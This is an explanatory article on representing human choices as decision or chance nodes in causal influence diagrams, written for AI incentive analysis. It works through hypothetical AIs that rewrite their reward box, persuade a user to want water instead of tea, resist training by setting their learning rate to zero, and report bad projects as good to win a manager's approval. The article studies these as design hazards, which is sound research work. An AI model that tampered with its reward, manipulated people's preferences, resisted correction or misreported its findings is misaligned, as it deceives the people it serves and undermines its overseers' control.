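# Modeling a human's choices as decision nodes in causal influence diagrams

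## Causal influence diagrams and decision nodes

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Each node stands for a variable, each arrow stands for a dependence between two variables, and the arrows never form a cycle. Unlike other causal graphs, a CID marks some variables as choices and others as the quantity the chooser tries to maximize. CIDs derive from influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses CIDs to represent a machine-learning system's situation and work out what behavior the system's objective favors.

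Researchers have since used CIDs for varied purposes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) used them to prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an AI's behavior can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback contains no errors. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents build a CID of their task before they act and revise it as they go. Much of the work on CIDs deals with AI systems that learn from people or take instructions from them, so the diagram has to include a person's choices as well as the AI's.

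### A small diagram

Reinforcement learning (RL) provides a simple example. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the RL agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training pushes the agent toward behavior with the highest expected sum of rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a running example in which the agent walks around a board pushing rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

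One move in this world takes four nodes. The action, A₁, is a square, or decision node, which is a variable whose rule the model leaves open for an agent to choose. The layout of the board after the move, S₂, is a circle, or chance node (some papers say "structure node"), which has a fixed probability rule given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The parents of S₂ are A₁, because moving changes the board, and S₁, the layout before the move, which is also a chance node. The reward, R₂, is a diamond, or utility node, with an arrow from S₂. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of its utility nodes.

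The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones. The absence of a direct arrow from A₁ to R₂ represents the assumption that a move affects the reward only by changing the board.

One more arrow runs from S₁ to A₁. Unlike the others, an arrow into a square is an information link, usually dotted, that shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The link from S₁ lets the agent look at the board before moving; without it, the agent would have to choose the same way whatever the layout. If the agent does not know at the outset which objects earn reward, past rewards are useful evidence, so *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) adds links from earlier states and rewards to later actions. The same paper notes that the modeler can represent the entire state of the world with one node or its parts with several.

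Strictly speaking, the agent chooses a decision rule rather than a single move. The rule gives a move, or a probability distribution over moves, for each board the agent might see. For example, "push right whenever a diamond is on the right" could be part of a rule. An agent's rules for all its decision nodes together form its policy, written π, and each rule can depend only on the parents of its own node.

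### Filling in the functions

So far the graph shows which variables depend on which, and nothing about how. The structural causal influence model, which Everitt and Carey's group defines in *Agent Incentives*, supplies the rest. Every variable except the decisions gets a function of its parents and of one random input of its own. For the board this might read

S₂ = f(S₁, A₁, ε),

where ε settles whether the agent slips on its way. All the chance in the model sits in these random inputs, which are independent of one another and follow a fixed distribution. Once their values and the agent's choices are known, everything else follows by calculation.

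A decision node has no function to determine its value until an agent picks one. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) describes the policy as this "missing" function. In its example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. Until the lecturer settles on a policy, the modeler cannot compute the test results. Afterwards, every variable has a function and the diagram is an ordinary causal model. The modeler can then compute the expected utility of that policy and do the same for others. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

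### Observing and intervening

An ordinary causal model can also represent interventions. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. X then no longer depends on its former causes, but it still affects other variables in the same way.

Evidence travels both ways along an arrow in a causal diagram, but influence travels only from cause to effect. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, illustrate this with a lawn sprinkler that is on with probability 30%. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on and turns green with probability 30% if it is off, so the overall probability of green grass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to 0.30/0.51, or about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler,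 so the probability that it was on given do(grass = green) is still 30%.

The gap between the two can reverse a practical conclusion, as it does in a made-up clinic from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everybody else. Under treatment 0 a patient recovers if younger than 0.4. Under treatment 1 the cutoff is lower by some amount Δ, so treatment 1 is the worse of the two. With Δ set at 0.2, the model gives these recovery rates:

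| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the patients whom physicians gave it to | 0% | 25% |
| If every patient had to take it | 40% | 20% |

The first row comes from observing and the second from intervening. Treatment 0 looks useless in the clinic's records because only the oldest patients get it. An AI that has to decide what to prescribe needs the second row, and the records of treatments and recoveries alone will not give it. (A structural causal influence model of the clinic would need a separate node for age, with arrows to both treatment and recovery, because the random inputs have to be independent.)

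### Two tests on the graph

Interventions make it possible to say exactly when an AI has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, which is, roughly, a reason to influence X because doing so raises the AI's utility. *Agent Incentives* compares the AI's expected utility under an optimal policy with what it would be if X alone responded as if the AI had made some other decision d, while everything else responded to the decision it really made. If the two differ, the AI's influence on X affects its expected utility. The incentive is present if they differ under every optimal policy.

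Nobody has to compute any of that to check a graph. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows all the way, leads from the AI's decision through X to its utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility.

A variable passes the test only if the agent is "both able and willing to control" it, as *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) puts it. Suppose a system recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts shift the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks, so the shifted opinions pass. The user's earlier opinions also affect the clicks, but they fail because no arrow leads to them from the choice of posts.

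If there is no such path, the AI has no instrumental control incentive on X under any functions that fit the graph, however capable it is. When a path exists, some functions would create the incentive and others might not. Suppose that political posts leave a user agitated and other posts leave the user calm, and that agitated users click 70% of the time and calm ones 50%, whichever post they see. The best policy is to show political posts. If the user's mood responded as though the system had shown something else, the click rate would drop to 50%, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on mood. If agitated and calm users both clicked 60% of the time, the path would still be in the diagram, but the incentive would be gone.

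A diagram can therefore show that a design lacks a bad incentive, but it cannot prove that a design has one. Even a finding that there is no bad incentive may be wrong if the modeler left out an influence, because the test only considers the arrows in the diagram. The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues warn that if other agents are present and adapt to changes, an AI can behave as if it had a control incentive that the single-decision test does not find.

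Sometimes a path exists but runs through one of the AI's own later decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) describes a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It has only a step count from a fitness tracker. The step count affects fitness only because the system reads it before making a recommendation.

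A second test, which Everitt and Hutter's group uses in the reward-tampering paper, covers this case. If every directed path from a variable to the AI's utility passes through at least one of the AI's own actions, then the AI's only possible motive for influencing the variable is to make it more informative about something else. Suppose, for example, that the user needs a high or a low intake with equal probability, the tracker points to the right one 80% of the time, and the system earns 1 for a correct recommendation and 0 otherwise. Following the tracker earns 0.8 on average. If the system could first repair the tracker's firmware so that it was always right, it would earn 1. If it jammed the tracker on "high", it would earn only 0.5 on average, because it would have destroyed its own evidence and would have to guess.

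The rule applies only if every path from the step count to the system's utility passes through the recommendation. If the system also earned a bonus for high step counts, another path would bypass the recommendation, and inflating the count could increase the system's utility. Physical activity already has such a path, since exercise improves fitness whatever the system recommends. An estimate of walking distance computed purely from the step count gives the system no information beyond the count itself, so the system has no reason to improve the estimate.

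### Reward and the people behind it

In an RL agent's diagram, the diamond-shaped nodes represent the rewards the system gives, which may differ from what anyone wanted. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward function, which captures what the human wants rewarded, from the implemented one, which determines what the system rewards. In one version of their board game, the implemented function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. It switches to rewarding diamonds if the agent walks to a square where a user is ready to correct the function. The agent can also get more reward by avoiding the user. This is feedback tampering, an AI's improper influence on the human feedback that trains or updates its reward function.

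In other systems, people supply the reward by judging what the AI produces. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of a rater who may approve a credible-sounding summary that leaves out the key points. The implemented reward is then high even though the intended reward is low. The rater reads the summary before judging it, so a directed path leads from the AI's output through the rater's judgment to the AI's reward. By the first test, the AI may have an incentive to influence the rater.

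That judgment is itself a choice, and so is the user's decision to correct the reward function. The physicians in the clinic also made choices, but Bareinboim and colleagues wrote their prescribing habit as a fixed function and, from the standpoint of the AI that learns from the records, counted it as part of the environment along with the patients' biology. Many diagrams omit such people. Friedl and colleagues remark that an AI's developers often remain implicit in the model, although they too are agents who can observe some variables and not others. How should a modeler draw a human's choice in the same causal graph as the AI's?

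## What the human's node should point to

The modeler has to say what the variable in the human's node stands for before choosing the node's shape. Take a guest who would like tea and an AI that brings drinks. The node could stand for what the guest asks for, for their approval of what the AI does, or for the preference behind both. These usually agree, so a diagram can often ignore the difference. They differ when the guest asks for water out of politeness, or praises the tea without tasting it.

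Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made similar distinctions on the explainer site Arbital. An AI could take the action its user would most approve of, the one the user would tell it to take, or the one the user would prefer it to take. Christiano argues that all three designs tolerate some errors, because even an AI with a very vague understanding of people could guess that killing the user is wrong by any of these standards.

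The AI may be able to change whichever one the modeler picks. A "stable pointer to value", a phrase from the alignment researcher Abram Demski, is a way of referring to what a human wants that the AI gains nothing by altering. What can go wrong is easiest to see if we first leave the human out.

### The reward box

Suppose the designers put the AI's goal in a box, a piece of software that outputs 1 if the person gets tea and 0 if not. The AI makes tea successfully 70% of the time. If it is a reward maximizer, it predicts what the box will output and plans to make that number as high as possible. Making tea gives an average output of 0.7, so if the AI knows how to rewrite the box to always output 1, it will do that instead.

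This is wireheading, which AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* defines as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly rather than achieving its goals in the world. Designers could try to penalize tampering, but Demski (2018) points out in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that they would have to anticipate every form of it, and the AI would keep getting smarter while the penalties stayed the same.

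An observation-utility agent, which Daniel Dewey described in 2011, uses the same box differently. It predicts the future that each plan would lead to and runs the box, as it is now, on that prediction:

- A reward maximizer picks the plan with the highest E[B_later(future)].
- An observation-utility agent picks the plan with the highest E[B_now(future)].

B_now is the function in the box at the time of planning, and B_later is the function in it afterwards. If the AI rewrote the box, its later self would have no reason to make tea, so the person would get none. B_now gives that future a 0, while making tea still scores 0.7.

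The later box still matters to this agent, because it steers what the agent does later. But that is a reason to protect the box, not to rewrite it. (It can also be a reason to stop the designers from correcting a mistake in the box.)

Demski compares the difference between the two agents to the difference between mentioning a word and using it. "Tea is hot" uses the word to talk about a drink, while "'tea' has three letters" mentions the word itself. Someone who promised to bring "whatever people call 'tea'" could get everyone to call water "tea" and then bring water, but that wouldn't keep a promise to bring tea. The reward maximizer is like the person who made the first promise, because its goal mentions whatever function is in the box, whereas the observation-utility agent uses the function to judge the world.

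### When the AI is unsure what to want

An observation-utility agent does not have to know its goal at the outset. Dewey lets it spread its belief over several candidate utility functions and update on what it observes. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, such an agent judges each possible future by the utility functions it would believe in if that future came about. In symbols,

value of action a = Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h),

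where h is a full history of the agent's actions and observations and U is a candidate utility function.

The post's example is a drone delivering a sandwich to a user who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a delivery to the right place scores 1, and finding out where the user is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged every plan by its present half-and-half mixture of goals, either delivery would score 0.5, and finding out first would lower that to 0.4. Dewey's formula gives 0.9 for finding out first, because the drone will then know which delivery the user wants. So "judge by the present goal" cannot mean judging every plan by the AI's present guess about the goal.

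But letting later information count creates a loophole. Suppose the drone could send a message that makes the user go home, with a penalty of 0.05. It would then know where to deliver, and the formula would give this plan 0.95, more than it gives finding out where the user already is. Finding out has an even chance of showing that the user is at home, so on average it leaves the drone's probability that the user is at home at 50%. The message raises that probability to 100% by changing the fact the drone was supposed to learn.

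Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces this kind of problem to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent learning values already has some, and these can give it a reason to manipulate what it learns next. Armstrong finds that designers can remove the problem completely for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but this restriction may be too tight for agents in general.

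### The easy problem and the hard problem

Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. It is easy because the designers have a box they can build into the AI's planning. The hard problem arises when they don't have one. If the goal is to satisfy a person, the AI has to learn the goal from that person, and it may be able to change them so they are easier to satisfy.

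In the tea drinker example, the AI succeeds at making tea 70% of the time and always succeeds at bringing water. It can also talk the person into wanting water, which lowers its utility by 0.1. Its goal could be to deliver what the person asks for at the end or what they wanted at the start. Under either goal, a correct delivery adds 1 to its utility.

| Plan | Scored by the final request | Scored by the original wish |
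|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bring water without persuasion | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade, then bring water | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Persuasion is the best plan when plans are scored by the final request, although it leaves the person without the drink they wanted. It doesn't have to be reliable, because the AI can still make tea if persuasion fails. If persuasion works with probability s, the plan scores s + 0.7(1 − s) − 0.1, which is more than 0.7 whenever s is above one third. Better tea-making would help, because an AI that succeeded 95% of the time would have no reason to accept the 0.1 penalty for persuasion. But the same AI might also get better at persuasion, which would reduce the penalty.

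In the diagram, a directed path leads from the AI's conversation through the final request to the AI's utility, so the AI may have an instrumental control incentive on the request. No arrow runs from the conversation to the original wish, because the wish came first. Everitt and Hutter's group would call the persuasion "feedback tampering", and they call the easy problem "reward function tampering".

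If the node always stands for the original wish, it ignores changes of mind that people make for good reasons, such as a hot afternoon. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the person will switch to water without any influence from the AI. An AI that never persuades anyone and follows the final request delivers the right drink with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79. If it follows the original wish instead, the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, because it makes tea for people who no longer want it. The designers want the AI to respect a change of mind unless the AI improperly caused it, and neither goal in the table includes that exception.

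The original wish may also be hard to determine. An adult helping a toddler could get almost any answer by choosing the questions carefully, and an AI much more capable than its user could do the same. Demski counts assistance games, in which the human and the AI share a payoff that only the human knows at the start, among the observation-utility designs. They avoid the easy problem, but the designers still have to define how much the human likes a plan, and the AI can usually manipulate whatever measure they choose.

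### Approval of one action at a time

Christiano's approval-directed agents are an attempt to solve the hard problem. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible next action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, without planning ahead to get better ratings later.

Suppose the person rates making tea at 0.6 and flattery at 0.5, but being flattered makes them rate everything 0.2 higher. An AI that maximizes the rating it receives would flatter them, because it would then get 0.7 instead of 0.6. An approval-directed agent compares the two actions as rated by the same person in the same mood, so it makes tea whether it uses their unflattered ratings (0.6 for tea and 0.5 for flattery) or their flattered ones (0.8 and 0.7).

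The ratings need to show how much better one action is than another. Christiano gives the example of an AI deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The AI believes its overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the AI drives across. The AI would take a detour if the overseer rated it only slightly below crossing when the bridge is sound. With a rating of 0.999 in that case, the detour's expected rating would be 0.999 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01, or about 0.999.

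Demski lists two main problems with approval-directed agents. It is hard to trust the learned model of human approval, and it is hard to make the agents competitive with AIs that plan ahead. Steven Byrnes (2026) explains why both problems are serious, while defending the basic idea, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*.

The AI needs a learned model of the overseer because no human could rate all its plans. Byrnes notes that one person going about their day already considers millions of plans a year, and expects a useful AI to need billions or trillions of evaluations. Many of its plans would also be in terms no human could follow. The learned model will sometimes mispredict the overseer's ratings. Even a perfect copy of the overseer would have blind spots, and an AI that searched through enough actions could find one whose description misleads the copy into approving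 it. Christiano would keep the overseer smarter than the process that proposes actions by improving the two together. Byrnes does not expect Christiano's algorithms for this, known as iterated distillation and amplification (the "IDA" of the title), to work very well.

The competitiveness problem comes from moving the overseer's judgment inside the AI's planning. If an AI working on nanotechnology thinks of exploring an effect that the overseer has never heard of, it cannot use a faithful model of the overseer to judge whether that is a good idea. Christiano accepts that the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever is weaker, the AI or the overseer. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

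Byrnes's defense relies on an analogy with human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and would enjoy Hugh's approval afterwards. But as soon as Alex thinks of the plan, the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled, so the plan feels bad. This imagined Hugh plays the role of the approval model, which counts against plans to manipulate the real Hugh.

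If Byrnes is right about the psychology, a capable mind can work this way, at least sometimes. Byrnes admits that other motives may still outweigh Alex's pride. A commenter on the post asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that the post contains no alignment plan and that he meant the human case to be studied, not copied directly into an AI. The post does not solve either of Demski's problems.

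### An AI inside its own goal

Demski also describes a case in which the hard problem appears even though the AI's goal is fixed and doesn't depend on any living person's opinion. The AI is supposed to do what an imaginary version of human society would decide is best after deliberating under ideal conditions, a goal known as coherent extrapolated volition. The AI cannot simulate this society, so it has to reason about what the society would decide. Its uncertainty is like a mathematician's about a digit of π that has a definite value but that nobody has calculated.

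Suppose the AI works out that the ideal society would contain an exact copy of the AI. This might happen if the society realized that it was a thought experiment for making decisions about the real world, and simulated the real world to understand what it was deciding about. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of the society's decisions. Because the two reason identically, the copy would do whatever the AI decides to do in that position. The AI could therefore make the society choose a goal very easy to satisfy.

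The designers could try to specify an ideal society that never builds such copies. Demski prefers not to make the design's safety depend on assumptions about what humans do, and instead proposes that the AI ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function. It would plan as if it could affect only the real world. This resembles an indifference method, which makes an AI plan as if it could not change a chosen variable.

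The proposal also resembles causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. The main rival, evidential decision theory, evaluates an action by how well things are expected to go given that the agent takes it, so an action can count as evidence about things it does not cause, much as green grass is evidence about the sprinkler.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the society would choose an easy goal, which the AI would achieve even if it did nothing, and a 90% chance that it would choose a demanding goal, which the AI would achieve half the time if it worked and never if it did nothing. The AI's actions in the real world don't affect the society's decision, so a causal reasoner keeps these odds fixed. Its chance of achieving the goal is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if it works and 0.1 if it does nothing, so it works. An evidential reasoner also considers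 the plan "take over the society if I am the copy, and do nothing if I am not". Choosing that plan is evidence that the copy chooses it too, which makes the easy goal certain. The plan therefore gives the AI a 100% chance of achieving the goal, so the real AI does nothing.

Demski sees behind both halves of this comparison the idea that an agent should change its beliefs to fit the world and change the world to fit its goals. Wireheading reverses the second part, because the agent changes its goals to fit whatever is easy to bring about.

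Causal decision theory would not protect the tea drinker, though. Talking someone into wanting water causes them to ask for it, so a causal reasoner that scores itself by the final request still prefers persuasion, by 0.9 to 0.7. It would leave the person alone only if it ignored an influence it really has. Demski expects some of these ideas to fail on closer inspection.

### Does the AI want reward at all?

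Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Demski's account that the easy and hard problems both rest on a misunderstanding of RL. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior. Rewarding a system for picking up trash might make it better at recognizing trash and more inclined to look for it, without making it care about the reward signal. Turner would therefore ask which sequence of rewards instills good values, instead of treating human judgment as a black box for the AI to satisfy. Turner thinks skillful training on human feedback can instill those values.

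Dewey had written that reinforcement learners maximize expected reward "by definition", and Demski conceded in reply that this is a false explanation of wireheading. Demski wrote that the real worry is that the feedback cannot discourage wireheading. An AI with an accurate model of the process that produces the rewards will predict them at least as well as an AI with a model of what the designers meant to reward, because whenever the two models' predictions differ, the first is right. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes a similar argument. If people give an AI a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the AI may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can prove it wrong.

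Turner answered that timing matters. An AI might come to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learned how rewards work, training might have almost no power left to make it care about rewards. Demski disagreed, with low confidence, arguing that a neural network seems to have all the competing hypotheses available from the start, so the order of the training data matters little. Turner thought this argument would also rule out cases where order does matter. For example, an AI that cares about diamonds could discover that it is in training and set its own learning rate to zero, and no later reward would then change it.

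The exchange did not settle the matter, and the answer may depend on the algorithm. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. *Reward is the optimization target* defends a narrower version of Turner's claim, that running a policy trained with current RL methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes an agent that treats rewards as observations about a hidden value and aims at that value.

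For the modeler, the dispute is about what to put in the utility node (the diamond). Reward belongs there if the AI explicitly searches for plans with high predicted reward. But if a network only received rewards during past training, putting reward there is a guess about what it learned to pursue.

Even on Turner's view, designers still need to say what the human's node stands for. Demski points out that they could train an AI on examples, punishing it for tampering with its reward circuits and rewarding it for refraining, and still not cover manipulation of the human. They are more likely to notice this gap if they first write down what they want the AI to learn. With the tea drinker, the designers would still have to decide whether to reward the AI for the drink the person wanted, the one they asked for or the one they praised.

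## Deciding whether the human's choice is a decision node or a chance node

After deciding what the human's node represents, the modeler draws it as a square or a circle. A square makes it a human decision node, whose rule the human chooses, while a circle makes it a chance node, whose rule is fixed in advance.

An invented example shows what depends on this. An AI inspects proposed projects and reports to a manager that each one is "good" or "bad". The manager sees only the report, and then approves or rejects the project. A project is good with probability 0.6. Approving a good project is worth 1 to the manager, approving a bad one is worth −2, and rejecting is worth 0. The AI gets 1 whenever the manager approves, whatever the project is like. The main path in the diagram is

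quality → report → approval → AI's utility,

and the manager's utility depends on quality and approval.

If the AI reports honestly and the manager believes it, the manager approves 60% of projects and gains 0.6 per project on average. The AI might get more approvals by lying, but that depends on how the manager would react to an AI that lies. A decision node and a chance node represent that reaction differently.

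### The human as part of the environment

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied software that helps a computer user find a folder. The assistant sees which folders the user opens but not which one the user is looking for, and it can offer shortcuts. A fixed rule gives the probability of each next step the user might take, given the current folder and the destination. When the assistant predicts where a shortcut would lead, it accounts for both the shortcut's effect and the user's next step. Because this rule is fixed, the user's steps would be chance nodes in a CID, drawn as circles.

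The user's rule "need not be optimal in any sense", so the model also covers users who get lost or click at random. The assistant can learn the rule from the user's past behavior, and it learns faster if it starts by assuming that the user is close to rational. The assistants substantially reduced users' work in folder navigation and two game-like tasks.

A fixed rule for the human's choice can still take the AI's action as an input. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, the probability of each human action depends on the person's current beliefs, their cognitive limits and the help the AI has just given.

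In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) model a person's request to shut an AI down as a chance node (a circle) because they are studying only the AI's decisions. Their model allows any human policy, whereas an earlier model of the same situation, the off-switch game, allows only rational or approximately rational ones. Their diagram still includes the human's utility, so a model can treat a person's choice as a chance node and still represent their interests.

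### The human as a second decision-maker

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts Fern's approach with its own, which treats the human as an actor in an assistance game where human and robot share a payoff. The paper calls this treatment "crucial to modeling the human's incentive to *teach*".

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, but the robot starts out considering all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8. If the person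 makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

A chance node with the rule "make whatever is worth most" would never produce that lesson. The modeler could write teaching into the node's rule, but would have to know in advance how the person teaches. With a decision node, the teaching follows from the person's utility and the way the robot learns.

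The robot's conclusions also depend on whether the person is teaching. If someone who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, the robot can infer that θ is above 0.5. It can infer that θ is above about 0.55 if the person is teaching, because a teacher with θ closer to 0.5 would have made one of each. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what the robot should learn from an action depends on the human's entire policy.

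### When the arrows change too

Published diagrams that differ in whether the human's choice is a decision node or a chance node often differ in their arrows too, which makes it hard to tell what effect the node type has. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* compares assistance games with reward modeling, in which an AI learns what to reward from human feedback such as ratings. In the reward-modeling diagram, a fixed process generates the feedback from the AI's past behavior and the human's preferences, whereas the assistance-game diagram shows the human's actions as decision nodes, colored green to distinguish them from the AI's blue ones.

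| | Reward modeling | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Human's variable | Feedback from a fixed process | Action chosen by the human |
| What it affects | Later rewards | The next state |
| Route from the human's preferences to the reward | Through the feedback | Direct |
| Does the AI see its rewards? | Yes | No |

In both diagrams, a directed path leads from the AI's actions through the human's variable to the AI's reward, so the AI may have a reason to influence the human. In reward modeling, the AI can gain reward from feedback that misrepresents the human's preferences. In the assistance game, the reward depends directly on those preferences, which the AI's actions don't affect, so the AI gains only if the human's action leads to something the human prefers. The arrow from preferences to reward provides this protection, which would remain if the modeler drew the human's actions as chance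 nodes.

The modeler faces the same choice for other participants. In some versions of reward modeling, previously trained AIs help produce the feedback. The paper's team could have drawn these AIs as decision-makers too, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight.

### Games on a graph

A diagram with squares for both the AI and the human is a multi-agent influence diagram, in which decisions and utilities belong to two or more agents. Each agent chooses a policy to maximize its own expected utility.

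The best policy for one agent usually depends on what the other does. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent more, with everyone else's policies held fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others. For the manager M and the AI, this means that

U_M(π_M, π_AI) ≥ U_M(π′_M, π_AI) for every alternative policy π′_M,

and that the same holds for the AI with the roles reversed.

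Some Nash equilibria depend on empty threats. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give the example of two self-driving taxis that can wait outside an expensive hotel or a cheap one next to it. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped. If the second taxi's rule is to stop at the expensive hotel no matter what, the first does best to take the cheap one, and neither can gain by changing its policy alone. But if the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would earn more by going to the cheap hotel (3) than by joining it (2). A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that the agents could solve separately, including parts they never reach.

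The taxis also show a kind of influence that is missing from the ordinary diagram. The second taxi's rule can affect where the first one stops, but no arrow runs from the second taxi's choice to the first taxi's, because the second choice comes later. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a node for each agent's rule, with arrows showing which rules depend on which. An AI could influence a human in the same way. If the manager knows that the AI will stop working for a week after every rejection, the manager has a reason to approve more projects, even though the AI acts only after the manager has decided.

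### The same probabilities from either shape

Once an agent has chosen a rule for a square, the modeler can replace the square with a circle that has the same rule. Suppose the manager decides to approve exactly the projects that the AI reports as good. The probability of any combination of quality, report and approval is then

P(quality) × P(report | quality) × P(approval | report).

The last factor is the manager's rule. It is the same whether the manager chose the rule or the modeler wrote it into a chance node. Hammond and colleagues (2021) replace decision nodes with chance nodes in this way to turn a multi-agent diagram into an ordinary probabilistic model.

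With an honest AI, both shapes therefore give an approval rate of 60% and an average value of 0.6 for the manager. Records of past reports and approvals cannot show which shape is right if neither party changed its rule while they were being made. (*Discovering Agents* is about how to find the agents in a system, which takes evidence of how behavior adapts.)

Decision nodes and chance nodes can give different answers when the AI's rule changes. Suppose the developers replace the honest AI with one that calls every project good. If the manager doesn't find out, they go on approving whatever the AI calls good. The approval rate rises to 100%, and the manager's average value falls to 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If the manager knows about the change before choosing a rule, the reports are useless to them. Approving everything would lose an average of 0.2 per project, so they reject everything and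 get 0.

The 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues makes this distinction for games in general. Agents can adapt to an intervention they know about before choosing their policies, but not to one that comes afterwards. A chance node with the manager's old rule covers only the case in which the manager doesn't adapt.

### What the AI would report

Now let the AI choose how to report. The result depends on how the manager responds and on what the AI is trying to maximize:

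| Manager | AI maximizes | AI's reports | Approval rate | Manager's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts a "good" report (circle) | Approval | Every project is "good" | 1 | −0.2 |
| Knows the policy the AI has committed to (square) | Approval | All good projects and 75% of bad ones are "good" | 0.9 | 0 |
| Faces an AI that cannot commit (square) | Approval | Nothing the manager can use | 0 | 0 |
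| Trusts or responds (either shape) | Manager's value | Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The trusting manager's rule works well with an honest AI, but nothing in the circle makes the manager drop it when the AI starts to lie.

A manager who knows the AI's policy will not accept a "good" report for every project, but the AI can still mislead them. Suppose the AI commits to calling every good project good, along with a fraction s of the bad ones. A manager who approves after each "good" report gets

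0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × s × 2 = 0.6 − 0.8s

per project. This is at least as good as rejecting everything if s is no more than 0.75. At 0.75, the approval rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, and one in three approved projects is bad. The manager is then exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting after a "good" report, and the table assumes that they approve. If the AI lied about 74% of bad projects instead, the manager would be slightly better off approving, and the approval rate would still be almost 0.9.

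Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The manager is rational and knows exactly how often the AI lies, but gets none of the 0.6 that honest reports would bring. Making the approval a decision node does not block the AI's influence, because the manager still reads the report. Removing the arrow from the report to the approval would block it, but without any report the manager would reject every project and get 0, so the manager needs the AI to influence the decision through honest reports.

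Without commitment, the AI can choose its report after seeing each project. If "good" reports got more approvals, the AI would call every project good, and a manager who understood this would reject them all. The approval rate is 0 in every Nash equilibrium. Commitment therefore raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 0.9 but doesn't benefit the manager. A real AI system resembles the committed one if its training has fixed how it reports and its users have seen enough reports to know the pattern.

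If the AI has the same utility as the manager, honest reporting is optimal. The manager then approves every good project and no bad ones, which gives an expected utility of 0.6, the highest any pair of policies can achieve. This holds whether the manager is modeled as a chance node that trusts the report or as a decision node, so in this example changing the AI's utility matters more than changing the manager's node type.

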